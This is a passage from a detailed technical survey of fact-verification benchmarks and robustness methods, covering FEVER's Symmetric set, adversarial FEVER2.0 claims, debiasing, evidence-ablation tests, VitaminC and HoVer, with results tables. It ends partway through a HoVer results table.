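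The right-hand scores leave out the original FEVER pairs, which makes the drop in scores look larger. It also means the 50% rule doesn't apply exactly, because that rule needs all four combinations. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (Thorne and Vlachos, 2020) used a later version of the set with 1,420 pairs, in which every claim appears with both verdicts. On the test half of that set, BERT scored 74.8% and RoBERTa 78.3%, compared with 87% and 88% on FEVER with three labels.

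The test measures whether a verdict changes when the evidence does. This matters because evidence changes in practice. Schuster and colleagues cite the claim "Halep failed to ever win a Wimbledon title", which was true until July 2019. The test can't show whether a model failed because of a give-away phrase or because it remembered a fact from pre-training. It also has no NEI claims and, as *Coarse-to-Fine Memory Matching for Joint Retrieval and Classification* (2020) points out, covers only claims that a single sentence can settle.

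### Claims written to break verifiers

The second FEVER competition looked for weaknesses more broadly. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2019), in *The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task*, describe three phases:

1. *Builders* trained complete systems on FEVER. With the entries from the first competition, there were eight.
2. *Breakers* wrote up to 1,000 new claims each, balanced across the three verdicts, to make those systems fail. They could try out small batches on the systems twice a day.
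3. *Fixers* received half of the breakers' claims and tried to repair a system.

All eight systems did much worse on the new claims. The system with the best original FEVER score fell from 68.5% to 35.8%. Some of this loss came from the search, since the FEVER score also depends on finding the right evidence. For one set of paraphrased claims, the systems got 43% of the verdicts right on average but never found the right evidence. Verdicts were less accurate under other attacks. When breakers rewrote dates, for example changing "in 2001" to "4 years before 2005", the systems got 34% of verdicts right, about what guessing would give. On claims that required comparing the sizes of regions, they got 16%. These samples are small, with 94 and 38 claims. The only team to enter the last phase added rules for date arithmetic and a better search across linked pages, which raised its score on the breakers'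 claims from 32.9% to 36.6%.

Claims like these can be faulty, especially when software writes them. One rule turned "Chinatown's producer is a Gemini" into "There is a Gemini called Chinatown's producer". Other rules deleted words such as "only", which can change the correct verdict. If the label isn't updated, a system that gives the right verdict is counted as fooled. The competition's original rules, in *Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification* (2019), excluded faulty claims from scoring. In the final version, the organisers checked the claims and multiplied each attack's failure rate (100% minus the systems' average FEVER score) by the share of its claims that were sound. They called the result *potency*.

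Thorne's own experiments with several automatic attacks show how much this matters:

| How the claims were altered | Failure rate | Sound claims | Potency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules that negate the claim | 42.1% | 95.7% | 40.3% |
| Not at all (ordinary FEVER claims) | 37.0% | 91.2% | 33.8% |
| Machine paraphrase with synonyms | 57.3% | 33.3% | 19.1% |
| Rules that software found by attacking BERT | 49.6% | 27.5% | 13.6% |

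Systems fail most often on claims paraphrased with synonyms, but after the discount for faulty claims, this attack is weaker than leaving the claims unchanged. The discount is rough because it assumes that systems fail equally often on sound and faulty claims, but ignoring the faulty claims would be worse.

Thorne also tested the hand-written rules on verifiers that were given gold evidence, so retrieval errors couldn't affect the results. Some rules only rephrased a claim, while others negated it. "Bullitt is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni" is refuted, so "Bullitt is not a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni" is supported, although FEVER claims containing "not" are usually refuted. On the rewritten claims, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 86.9% to 67.4%, and ESIM's from 76.8% to 49.2%. Between 4% and 12% of the rewritten claims were faulty, compared with 9% of ordinary FEVER claims, so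 bad examples can't explain much of the fall.

### Weakening the shortcut during training

Schuster and colleagues tried to stop give-away phrases from predicting the verdict by re-weighting the training examples. Suppose "did not" occurs in 100 claims, of which 83 are refuted. If each of the other 17 counted about nine times, refuted claims would make up only 35% of the total weight, and the phrase would no longer predict the verdict. Because a claim contains many phrases, an optimiser chooses an extra weight, α, for each claim that takes all the phrases into account. It minimises the sum, over all phrases, of the weighted share of each phrase's most common verdict, with a penalty for large weights. During training, each claim's loss is multiplied by 1 + α.

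This lowered the refuted share for "did not" from 83% to 35%, but accuracy on the newly written pairs improved only slightly, with BERT rising from 58.3% to 61.6%. BERT's accuracy on FEVER fell from 86.2% to 84.6%. ESIM gained about as much as BERT on the new pairs and lost nearly 5 points on FEVER. The dataset's code page, *Symmetric evaluation set based on the FEVER (fact verification) dataset*, reports a standard deviation of 1.6 points across five training runs of the unweighted BERT, so BERT's 3.3-point gain is only about twice that.

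*End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) reports a larger gain, of 9.8 points, from *product of experts*. A claim-only model trains alongside the verifier, and the loss is computed from the product of the two models' probabilities for each verdict. If the claim's wording is enough to predict the verdict, the product is nearly right whatever the verifier does, so the verifier learns little from that example. It learns mostly from claims whose wording is uninformative or misleading. After training, the claim-only model is no longer needed. However, Thorne found no setting of this method that improved the ESIM network's score on the Symmetric set.

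Both methods require knowing that the shortcut is in the claim. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) describes a version that replaces the claim-only model with a very small BERT that is given both the claim and the evidence, on the theory that a weak model will learn whatever shortcuts exist. The main BERT model gained less this way, from 55.1% to 60.0%, and lost 3.6 points on FEVER.

### Fine-tuning on symmetric examples

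Thorne and Vlachos took a trained verifier and continued its training on about 700 symmetric pairs, keeping the other half of the set for testing. The risk is that the model forgets what it learned from FEVER. They limited this with *elastic weight consolidation* (EWC), which adds a penalty to the loss:

loss = loss on the new examples + Σ (λ/2) × *F*ᵢ × (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

The sum runs over all the model's weights, where θᵢ* is a weight's value before the extra training and θᵢ is its value now. *F*ᵢ, the Fisher information, estimates how much the model's predictions on FEVER depend on that weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ at 10 million, the value that worked best, moving a weight by 0.01 adds 0.05 to the loss if *F*ᵢ is 0.0001, but only 0.0005 if *F*ᵢ is 0.000001. The penalty therefore keeps the weights that matter most for FEVER close to their old values and lets the others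 move more.

| Training | BERT: FEVER | BERT: Symmetric | RoBERTa: FEVER | RoBERTa: Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER only | 86.9% | 74.8% | 88.1% | 78.3% |
| FEVER and symmetric pairs mixed | 86.9% | 79.2% | 88.1% | 87.0% |
| FEVER, then symmetric pairs | 78.8% | 87.1% | 82.5% | 91.0% |
| FEVER, then symmetric pairs with EWC | 82.2% | 85.1% | 85.1% | 89.6% |

EWC recovers between a third and a half of the accuracy lost on FEVER, but loses 1 to 2 points on the Symmetric set. For RoBERTa, mixing the symmetric pairs into FEVER looks better, since it gains almost 9 points without losing accuracy on FEVER.

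These gains are much larger than those from re-weighting, but the test pairs come from the same source as the new training pairs. The symmetric pairs also have no NEI label, so some of the improvement may come from models learning to stop answering NEI, which would lower their accuracy on FEVER. VitaminC applies the idea of contrasting evidence to a whole training set.

### Hiding names, and transfer to the Fake News Challenge

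Models can also use names as shortcuts. In early experiments for *On the Importance of Delexicalization for Fact Verification* (2019), Suntwal, Paul and colleagues found that 31 of the 34 statements containing "American Author" had the same label. They tried replacing each name with its type and a number, a form of *delexicalisation*. "Singapore Airlines" becomes "organization-c1" in both the claim and the evidence, so a model can tell that the two texts mention the same organisation, but not which one. The name-finding software makes mistakes, however. In the same example, it recognised "Airbus A380" in the claim but missed "A380" in the evidence, which broke the link between them.

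They trained a decomposable attention model on FEVER and tested it on FEVER and on the Fake News Challenge:

| Text the model reads | FEVER | Fake News Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.4% | 48.9% |
| Names deleted | 75.3% | 40.2% |
| Names replaced by types | 76.2% | 46.3% |
| Names replaced by types and numbers | 82.3% | 53.6% |

Numbered labels improve transfer by 4.7 points but lower performance on FEVER by about 1 point. Without the numbers, transfer is worse than with the original text, so the model evidently needs information about which names match.

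The benefit of hiding names did not carry over to BERT, a stronger encoder. In *Data and Model Distillation as a Solution for Domain-transferable Fact Verification* (Mithun, Suntwal and Surdeanu, 2021), BERT scored 68.9% on the Fake News Challenge when trained on FEVER's original text, but only 54.3% when trained with names hidden. Training two models together raised the score to 73.1%. A "student" was trained on the text with names hidden and a "teacher" on the original, with a penalty when their predictions differed. A follow-up by the same researchers, *Students Who Study Together Learn Better* (2021), trained several models together on differently masked versions of the text. When the training data was FEVER, the model trained on the original text did best. Training models to agree may therefore help more than hiding names does.

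It is hard to tell from these numbers how well fact verification transfers, because the Fake News Challenge is a different task. Its labels describe a news article's *stance* towards a headline, which can be "agree", "disagree", "discuss" or "unrelated". An article can agree with a headline without offering any evidence for it. To make the labels match, Suntwal and colleagues relabelled FEVER's supported claims as "agree" and its refuted claims as "disagree". NEI claims became "discuss" if their text came from the nearest Wikipedia page and "unrelated" if it was chosen at random.

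About 73% of the Fake News Challenge's pairs are unrelated, so a model that always gave that answer would be right about 73% of the time. If the scores above are plain accuracy, as the tables in these papers label them, even the best of them only matches that. (Suntwal and colleagues' text calls the same 4.7-point gain an improvement in "FNC score", so the measure is not certain.)

### Taking the evidence away from language models

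A large language model that reaches a correct verdict without evidence may be relying on memory rather than the claim's wording. Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, found that Llama 3.1 could reach a verdict on about half of a set of claims using only what it had learned in training. In *CaseFacts* (2026), a language model judging claims about US Supreme Court law got 60.0% of verdicts right without web search and 57.4% with it. ClimateCheck is similar in that poor evidence lowered accuracy. Some researchers see an opportunity in this, and *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) treats judging claims from memory as a task in its own right. In a verifier, though, relying on memory is a fault, because the verdict should be based on the evidence supplied, which may be newer than what the model learned in training.

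Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, test for this by removing evidence step by step:

1. The model receives a claim and a numbered list of sentences. It returns a verdict and the numbers of the sentences that justify it.
2. The software deletes those sentences and puts the claim to the model again.
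3. This continues for four rounds of deletion.

The test uses only supported and refuted claims, so an ideal verifier starts with the right verdict and switches to NEI once its evidence is gone. *Immediate sensitivity* is the share of the initial accuracy that disappears after the first deletion. Llama-3.1-8B was right on 83.1% of FEVER claims and had a sensitivity of 43.8%, so it still gave the original verdict on about 47% of claims after losing the sentences it had cited. After four rounds of deletion, it still did so on about 27%. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and Qwen-2.5-32B also kept many of their verdicts, though these are all small or fairly old models by late 2026.

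A verdict that stays the same when the annotated evidence is removed isn't always a mistake, because another sentence may support it equally well. FEVER's annotators missed more than a quarter of the usable evidence, and Deng and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

Their remedy, REAL (Rigorous Evidence Ablation Learning), uses each FEVER training claim twice. The first time, the model sees all the sentences and has to return the correct verdict and evidence. The second time, the evidence is missing and the correct answer is NEI. To avoid leaving usable evidence behind, three other language models look for sentences that the annotators missed, and the software also removes those that most of the three agree on. Deng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B this way, using LoRA, and compared it with the untrained model and with ordinary fine-tuning on FEVER. None of the models had training examples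 from the other three datasets, which contain claims about science (SciFact), climate (Climate-FEVER) and COVID-19 (Check-COVID):

| | Accuracy: no fine-tuning | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: REAL | Sensitivity: no fine-tuning | Sensitivity: ordinary | Sensitivity: REAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 83.1% | 96.2% | 95.7% | 43.8% | 10.8% | 99.1% |
| SciFact | 82.7% | 90.0% | 89.4% | 47.7% | 9.8% | 92.2% |
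| Climate-FEVER | 69.4% | 84.5% | 74.9% | 37.1% | 3.9% | 95.6% |
| Check-COVID | 83.1% | 87.9% | 88.9% | 44.7% | 9.2% | 92.6% |

Ordinary fine-tuning produced the highest accuracy on FEVER but the lowest sensitivity to evidence. The fine-tuned model still gave the original verdict on about 86% of FEVER claims after the evidence was removed. Deng and colleagues left "not enough info" (NEI) claims out of the training data, so this model never saw an example where NEI was the right answer. That is a simpler explanation for at least part of the result than memory, which they propose as the cause. A fairer comparison would be a model fine-tuned on all of FEVER, with on-topic text for the NEI claims.

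REAL's sensitivity stays above 92% on the other datasets. Its accuracy is higher than the untrained model's on all four, but on Climate-FEVER it is almost 10 points below ordinary fine-tuning. Climate-FEVER provides isolated sentences from several sources instead of a continuous document, and a model that has learned to answer NEI when support is missing probably does so more often there. Every such answer counts as an error because the test has no NEI claims.

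## VitaminC and training on pairs of nearly identical evidence

The Symmetric set exposed the weaknesses of FEVER-trained models but was far too small to train a verifier from scratch. VitaminC, which Schuster and colleagues released in 2021, applies the same idea to 488,904 claim-evidence pairs. Two-thirds come from Wikipedia's revision history. When an editor changes a fact in an article, the old and new sentences are nearly identical, but a claim can be true according to one and false according to the other. A claim with two such versions of its evidence is called a *contrastive pair*.

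### From Wikipedia edits to claims

The team built the main part of the dataset in four steps:

1. They collected the 5,000 most-viewed English Wikipedia articles, the articles these link to, every article in FEVER and, in May 2020, all articles about COVID-19. Together these had about 200 million revisions.
2. Most edits only fix grammar, rephrase a sentence or add links. A BERT classifier picked out the 305,000 or so edited sentences that were most likely to involve a change of fact.
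3. Annotators read these and marked 107,056 of them (35%) as real factual changes.
4. A group of 70 native English speakers wrote two claims for each edit where possible. The old sentence supports the first claim and the new one refutes it. For the second claim, it is the other way round.

One edit concerned Toyota's hybrid cars. It raised the sales of the Prius family from 4.7 million to 5.264 million units, and lowered their share of the company's worldwide sales from 66.8% to 65.4%. The two claims and two sentences give four pairs:

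| | Before the edit: 4.7 million, 66.8% | After the edit: 5.264 million, 65.4% |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim 1: Prius sold less than 5 million units, over 65.5% of sales** | Supported | Refuted |
| **Claim 2: Prius sold more than 5 million units, less than 65.5% of sales** | Refuted | Supported |

Neither claim repeats a figure from either sentence, so matching words won't help a verifier here. It has to compare 4.7 and 5.264 with 5. The annotators had instructions to avoid copying exact phrases and values, because otherwise claims would share more words with the evidence that supports them than with the evidence that refutes them. (The edit also moved the end of the sales period from September 2014 back to July 2014, even though the total went up, so one version of the sentence is probably wrong, but that doesn't affect the verdicts.)

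Many edits add or remove a fact without contradicting anything. For these edits, annotators wrote a single claim that one version supports and the other neither supports nor refutes (NEI). The real edits therefore produced 325,724 pairs, about three per edit.

Real edits mostly concern facts that change often or need correcting. Of 100 claims that Schuster and colleagues sampled from this part, 48 were about quantities, and about 15% of all its claims are about COVID-19. To cover more stable facts, such as birthplaces and occupations, the team also expanded FEVER pairs by the method behind the Symmetric set: annotators invented a revision of the evidence and wrote an opposing claim. This added 163,180 pairs. The training data breaks down as follows:

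| | Supported | Refuted | NEI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real edits | 124,864 | 71,108 | 52,981 |
| Invented edits | 60,850 | 60,850 | 0 |

When three more annotators labelled 2,000 pairs, Fleiss's kappa was 0.71, about the same as for FEVER and SNLI.

### Why the claim alone is not enough

A claim-only BERT scored 61.7% on FEVER, but such a model can hardly beat 50% on VitaminC because, as in the Symmetric set, each claim is paired with two pieces of evidence that lead to different verdicts. One of the two always supports the claim, so a model can reach 50% by answering "supported" every time. Schuster and colleagues trained a claim-only model on the real edits, and it scored exactly 50%. A phrase like "did not" may still be more common in some kinds of claim than in others, but a model can't use it to work out which version of the evidence it has.

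For the same reason, a model can't rely on facts it remembers from pre-training. It might have learned who owns Cartoon Network, but the correct verdict depends on the owner named in the evidence. Schuster and colleagues tried a few examples on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, with six solved examples in the prompt. Given the claim that less than 90,000 people live in Beaverton, Oregon, GPT-3 correctly answered "false" when the evidence gave a population of 91,757, but wrongly gave the same answer when the evidence gave 86,205. It also wrongly answered "neither" to the claim that Turner Broadcasting System owned Cartoon Network, when the evidence named Disney as the only owner. These were exploratory tests of an old model, though Deng and colleagues found a related fault in newer ones.

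### Results for ALBERT

Schuster and colleagues trained ALBERT-xlarge on several datasets and compared the results. "Adversarial FEVER" in the table means the supported and refuted claims from the second FEVER competition, with gold evidence. The last row gives the share of FEVER claims on which the model's verdict changed when contrastive evidence replaced the original:

| Test | Trained on MNLI | Trained on FEVER | Trained on VitaminC | Trained on FEVER and VitaminC |
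|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 70.47% | 96.47% | 75.99% | 96.05% |
| VitaminC, real edits | 49.26% | 58.56% | 88.64% | 88.87% |
| VitaminC, invented edits | 74.58% | 84.22% | 93.84% | 94.01% |
| Adversarial FEVER | 53.52% | 72.58% | 82.51% | 80.94% |
| Symmetric set | 78.65% | 87.08% | 94.80% | 94.80% |
| Adversarial NLI | 36.38% | 36.03% | 42.66% | 40.31% |
| Verdicts that flip | 63.41% | 64.59% | 89.57% | 90.94% |

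The FEVER-trained model scores 96% on FEVER but 59% on real Wikipedia edits, where always answering "supported" would score 50%. The MNLI-trained model scores slightly below 50% on these edits. Adding VitaminC to the FEVER training data raises the score on real edits by 30 percentage points and the share of flipped verdicts by 26, and lowers accuracy on FEVER by only 0.42 points.

Training on VitaminC alone gives the best score on the adversarial claims, 82.51%. Adding FEVER also lowered the scores of two smaller models, from 71.41% to 68.80% for ALBERT-base and from 76.24% to 64.75% for BERT-base. A likely reason is that the phrases that give away the label in FEVER still lower the loss on the FEVER half of the mixed training data, so the model keeps learning them.

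### Is it just a bigger dataset?

VitaminC has 370,653 training pairs, while FEVER has 145,449 training claims. Schuster and colleagues trained all their models for the same number of steps, repeating examples from the smaller datasets, but a model learns less from a repeated example than from a new one. They therefore ran a second experiment in which every training set had 100,000 supported and refuted examples, and only the proportions of VitaminC and FEVER varied. Over three runs, accuracy on both adversarial FEVER and the Symmetric set rose as the share of VitaminC grew.

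Neither test set has any NEI claims, so a model gains points on both by answering NEI less often. NEI makes up 14% of VitaminC's training pairs and 25% of FEVER's, which could give VitaminC-trained models an advantage unrelated to comparing texts. The fixed-size experiment also addresses this concern, since it used no NEI examples from either dataset and VitaminC still helped.

The experiment can't show that the pairing causes the improvement, because VitaminC also differs from FEVER in its subjects, its many numerical comparisons and its rule against copying phrases. One could test the pairing directly by keeping only one piece of evidence per claim and training on the same number of examples.

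Earlier work gives some reason to doubt that training on pairs of this kind helps models generalise. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, studied SNLI examples that people had minimally edited to change the correct label. Models trained on this data generalised no better than models trained on a similar amount of ordinary SNLI data, and were sometimes less robust on difficult examples. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) reports that on SNLI such edits helped on new kinds of data only when there were fewer than 2,000 training examples. With more, ordinary examples worked better. However, for a fixed amount of data, models did better on new data when the training set included more kinds of edits.

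That could explain why VitaminC did better than edited SNLI. Its real edits come from Wikipedia editors who were updating case counts, correcting dates and removing myths, so they are probably more varied than edits that crowdworkers make on request. If so, a new dataset of contrastive pairs should prioritize variety over size.

### How much of the gain carries over

Some of the tests in the table closely resemble VitaminC's training data. The Symmetric set was made from FEVER claims by the same method as VitaminC's invented edits, so the rise from 87.08% to 94.80% on it is partly an in-domain result. The flipped verdicts have the same problem, since the contrastive evidence for FEVER claims presumably also comes from the invented edits.

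A flipped verdict can also be wrong. A model that moves from "supported" to NEI has flipped, even if the new evidence refutes the claim. A verifier that chose among the three verdicts at random would flip 67% of the time, slightly more often than the FEVER-trained ALBERT. *Pair accuracy*, the share of contrastive pairs on which both verdicts are right, would be a better measure. Schuster and colleagues don't report it, but their results on the invented edits limit the values it could have, because every claim in that test has exactly two pieces of evidence.

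The model trained on both datasets gets 5.99% of these verdicts wrong. If every error falls on a different claim, 11.98% of claims have an error and pair accuracy, the share of claims with both verdicts right, is 88%. If errors always occur in both verdicts on a claim, pair accuracy is 94%. The same calculation gives 68% to 84% for the FEVER-trained model. Adding VitaminC therefore raises pair accuracy by between 4 and 26 points.

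ALBERT-xlarge trained only on VitaminC scored 76% on FEVER and 79% on MNLI. The FEVER score isn't quite zero-shot transfer, because for every invented edit, VitaminC also contains the original FEVER claim with its original evidence. The training data therefore includes about 30,000 pairs taken from FEVER. Given that overlap, 76% is fairly low. Many of the errors are probably on NEI claims, because FEVER's NEI examples, which use a random sentence from a related article as evidence, look nothing like VitaminC's.

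The MNLI figure involves no such overlap, and it is far above the 38% that the same model, ALBERT-xlarge, reached after training on FEVER. But the size of that gap depends on the encoder. BERT-base scored 66.66% on MNLI after training on VitaminC and 61.90% after training on FEVER. Its gap was only about 5 points, compared with about 40 for ALBERT-xlarge, so the 38% seems to be partly peculiar to ALBERT.

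On Adversarial NLI, a more distant test, VitaminC raised ALBERT-xlarge's score from 36.03% to 42.66% and ALBERT-base's from 32.94% to 37.25%. BERT-base scored slightly lower with VitaminC (33.19%) than with FEVER (34.53%). Guessing among the three labels would score about 33%. VitaminC may help a strong encoder with this kind of inference, but all of these models get most of the examples wrong.

The best evidence for robustness is the 10-point gain on adversarial FEVER, because competitors wrote those claims before VitaminC existed and by other methods. But some of their attacks used dates and comparisons, which are also common in VitaminC's real edits, so the gain may reflect practice with numbers as well as closer attention to evidence. None of these test sets consists of claims that people made for their own reasons. Pan and colleagues later tested such claims.

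### The trigger set

The VitaminC paper also reports results on 186 claims built around *triggers*, words that push a verifier towards the wrong verdict. *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims* (Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein, 2020) introduced the method, which searches for words that change the verdicts of a FEVER-trained RoBERTa when placed in front of a claim. Many of the strongest were words like "nobody" and "nothing", which change a claim's meaning, so the new verdict was often correct. The paper therefore also required the claim to keep roughly its original meaning, as judged by a separate model.

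They then fine-tuned GPT-2, a 2019 language model, to write new claims containing the triggers, and labelled the claims by hand. RoBERTa's macro-F1 was 0.635 on these claims, compared with 0.866 on ordinary FEVER claims. Some of the new claims are very odd, such as one that Uganda "is against the African Great Lakes region", which has a sentence placing Uganda in that region as its evidence.

Accuracy on the 186 claims varied wildly:

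| Training data | ALBERT-base | ALBERT-xlarge | BERT-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 68.82% | 72.58% | 65.05% |
| FEVER | 3.33% | 32.80% | 69.89% |
| VitaminC | 86.67% | 67.20% | 63.98% |

VitaminC scores highest with the small ALBERT, MNLI with the large one and FEVER with BERT. Part of this variation is chance, since a score of 67% on 186 claims has a margin of error of about 7 points either way. Chance can't explain a jump from 3% to 70%, however, and the two most extreme figures, 3.33% and 86.67%, look suspect. No whole number of claims out of 186 gives either percentage, although all the other scores in the table fit. Schuster and colleagues warn that the set's small size makes its results vary a lot. The set offers no good evidence for or against VitaminC.

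### Wrong labels

*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) checked the labels of 160 VitaminC pairs. A group of language models first labeled each pair as supported or not, and disagreed with the dataset on 17.5% of them. Two experts then reviewed the disagreements and found that 8.1% of all the pairs had the wrong label. Allowing for the small sample, the paper estimates that at least 4.4% of the labels in the whole set are wrong. The true rate could be higher than the experts found, because nobody reviewed pairs on which the models agreed with a wrong label.

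If about 8% of the labels for the real edits are wrong, a perfect verifier would score about 92% on them, and ALBERT-xlarge's 88.87% is close to that limit. Wrong labels also harm training. Nahum and colleagues fine-tuned models on VitaminC and three other datasets, and found that removing or reversing the labels that conflicted with language models' most confident predictions improved performance by up to 4%.

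Wrong labels also make near-perfect scores suspicious. Dixit and Pandey report that their R2VC system scores 99.78% on VitaminC. If even 4% of the labels are wrong, a verifier should not agree with that many of them unless it has learned the mistakes. R2VC probably did learn them, since Dixit and Pandey built its fine-tuning data from all of VitaminC's splits, including the test set.

R2VC's FEVER score doesn't have this problem, but it is weak evidence of how useful VitaminC is as training data. Without its separate NLI classifier, the system scored less than 2 points above the 74.54% that the language model scored before fine-tuning. Most of R2VC's improvement on FEVER therefore seems to come from parts other than the fine-tuning.

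### When the evidence is about something else

VitaminC is still commonly used to train general-purpose verifiers. *SummaC* (2021) reports that a mix of VitaminC and MNLI worked best for finding inconsistencies between a summary and its source. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) uses a model trained on VitaminC and five other datasets as a baseline. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (Aarnes and Setty, 2026) uses VitaminC to train small language models to detect altered numbers in evidence. VitaminC is also used to test models trained on other data. In *Reasoning-CV* (2025), a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model beat GPT-4o on it.

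Retrievers often return sentences about the wrong person or event, and VitaminC's pairs do little to prepare a model for this. Both versions of the evidence come from the same sentence in the same article, so a model can safely treat the claim and the evidence as being about the same thing. Chen, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference*, tested what happens when they are about different things. They took claims from FEVER and VitaminC, retrieved Wikipedia sentences for them, and kept cases where the sentence came from the wrong page but an existing NLI model had still labeled the pair entailment or contradiction. For example, the model labeled a sentence about deposits of rare-earth elements as contradicting "Wales has a large region rich in coal deposits".

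The researchers labelled 1,143 such pairs by hand. Only 66 were real contradictions and 905 were neutral. They then trained T5-large, another pre-trained language model, on different datasets:

| Training data | Share of "contradiction" verdicts that were right | Share of neutral pairs recognised |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 8.4% | 22.0% |
| MNLI | 10.9% | 42.2% |
| FEVER | 6.3% | 66.7% |
| Adversarial NLI | 19.0% | 67.0% |
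| VitaminC | 19.6% | 67.4% |
| All five | 15.8% | 53.9% |
| All except VitaminC | 14.1% | 47.4% |

Training on VitaminC gives slightly better results than training on the other datasets, and leaving it out of the mix makes the results a little worse. Still, four out of five "contradiction" verdicts from the VitaminC-trained model were wrong. Precision is low partly because contradictions make up only about 6% of the set and every pair had already misled one model. But the FEVER-trained model's precision of 6.3% is no better than picking pairs at random, so VitaminC training clearly helps, though it is far from solving the problem.

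Chen and colleagues also tried removing entailment and contradiction examples whose two texts shared very few words, reasoning that many of these labels hold only if both texts describe the same situation, and then rebalanced the labels. With all five datasets included, this raised the share of neutral pairs recognised from 53.9% to 69.1%, and the share of contradiction verdicts that were correct from 15.8% to 20.3%. This is another reason to add NEI examples from the retriever when training a verifier that will work with a search engine, even if the training data includes VitaminC.

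## HoVer and claims that need several documents

VitaminC pairs each claim with one sentence at a time, and most of FEVER's claims need only one article, but many real claims combine facts from several places. *HOVER* (Jiang, Bordia and colleagues, 2020) introduced a dataset to study these, usually written HoVer, with 26,171 claims that each need two, three or four Wikipedia articles. Each article counts as one *hop*.

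### Adding hops to a claim

HoVer was built from HotpotQA, a set of questions that take two Wikipedia articles to answer. Crowdworkers merged each question and its answer into a claim. For example, the question of where the band behind the album *Telos* formed, with the answer Indianapolis, became the claim that *Telos* was an album by a band formed in Indianapolis. If at least two of three other workers approved the claim, it became a supported two-hop claim.

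To add a hop, a worker replaced a name in the claim with a description from another article that mentions that name. The table follows one claim about American motor racing, where NASCAR and CART are rival organisers:

| Hops | Claim, slightly reworded | Articles added |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Patrick Carpentier races a Ford Fusion, a car introduced for 2006, in a NASCAR series | Ford Fusion, Patrick Carpentier |
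| 3 | **The Rookie of the Year in CART's 1997 season** races a Ford Fusion, a car introduced for 2006, in a NASCAR series | 1997 CART season |
| 4 | The Rookie of the Year in CART's 1997 season races **the model that Trevor Bayne drives**, a car introduced for 2006, in a NASCAR series | Trevor Bayne |

Other four-hop versions describe NASCAR as the group that held an event at the Saugus Speedway, or identify the CART season by its last race. The underlying facts stay the same, but the search gets harder. From three hops on, the claim no longer names Carpentier, so a system has to get his name from the CART article before it can search for his article.

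Jiang and colleagues then altered these claims to make false ones. Workers negated them or made them more specific or more general, BERT replaced ordinary words, and software swapped names for others of the same type. Negation words often reveal the verdict in FEVER, so the team kept only some of the negated two-hop claims, and 60% of those contain no explicit negation. Name swaps can be just as revealing. One put the *New York Times* in a list of a film director's credits, which looks wrong even without evidence.

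*MExAS* (2026) reports that HoVer's 22,171 labelled training and development claims come from only 7,624 questions, or about three claims per question. Many of the claims are close variants of each other, with nearly the same evidence but different verdicts. VitaminC instead keeps the claim the same and changes the evidence.

### Why checking one sentence at a time fails

Some verifiers compare the claim with each evidence sentence separately and keep the highest entailment score. This can work for FEVER, where one sentence is usually enough. For the three-hop claim above, the evidence is:

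- The Ford Fusion article gives the model year but names no driver.
- Carpentier's article says that he raced a Ford Fusion in NASCAR, but the quoted sentence doesn't mention the rookie award or the model year.
- The CART article names Carpentier as Rookie of the Year and doesn't mention the car.

No single sentence entails the claim, so the correct NLI label for all three pairs is neutral. A perfect sentence-level model would give all three low entailment scores, so even the highest would be low, and the verifier would reject a claim that the evidence fully supports. The verifier can only get this claim right if its model gives a partial match a high entailment score, and then it will probably accept false claims too. For example, if the claim said 1996 instead of 1997, the first two sentences would match it just as well.

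A pair classifier avoids this by reading all the sentences together, so attention can connect "Patrick Carpentier" in one article with the same name in another. But the input can get too long. BERT accepts 512 tokens, and HoVer's four-hop development examples average 563 (Lu and Liu, 2024, *Mining the Explainability and Generalization*).

### Why HoVer has only two labels

HoVer's annotators originally chose among supported, refuted and NEI. Five workers labelled each claim except the original two-hop ones, and the team kept a claim if at least three agreed. When another annotator labelled a sample of 100 claims, only 63% of the labels matched the majority's. The match rose to 90% when refuted and NEI were merged into "not supported", so 27 of the 37 disagreements were about whether a claim was refuted or unproven.

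Jiang and colleagues give the example of a claim that Christian Bale starred in a 2010 film by an American director. According to the evidence, Christopher Nolan, an English director, directed *The Dark Knight* in 2010. (The film actually came out in 2008, but the verdict is the same.) "English" seems to contradict "American", but Bale could have made another film that year with an American director, so the right label is "not enough information" (NEI). Each added hop puts another description like "an American director" into the claim, which can make it unclear again whether the evidence contradicts the claim or is merely insufficient. The final dataset therefore has only two labels, supported and not supported.

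The merger makes it harder to add HoVer to FEVER or VitaminC as training data. Changing "not supported" to "refuted" would train the model to label the Bale claim refuted, against the guidelines. One option is to merge the labels in the other datasets too, but the verifier then can't tell a false claim from an unproven one. Another is to keep three outputs and, for HoVer's unsupported claims, add the probabilities of refuted and NEI before computing the loss. If a model gives 0.80 to supported, 0.15 to NEI and 0.05 to refuted, the loss is −ln(0.20), or 1.61. Training then lowers the probability of supported, and the model has to learn the difference between the other two labels from the three-label data.

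*ReflectFact* (2026) drops the NEI claims from EX-FEVER, another multi-hop dataset, to make it consistent with HoVer. But the labels still don't match. HoVer still includes NEI claims under the label "not supported", so that label covers more in HoVer than in the trimmed EX-FEVER.

### What BERT learned from HoVer

Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on HoVer and tested it on the development set. They also measured how well people did on 100 of the claims:

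| | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, claim only | 57.5% | 67.7% | 63.6% | 63.7% |
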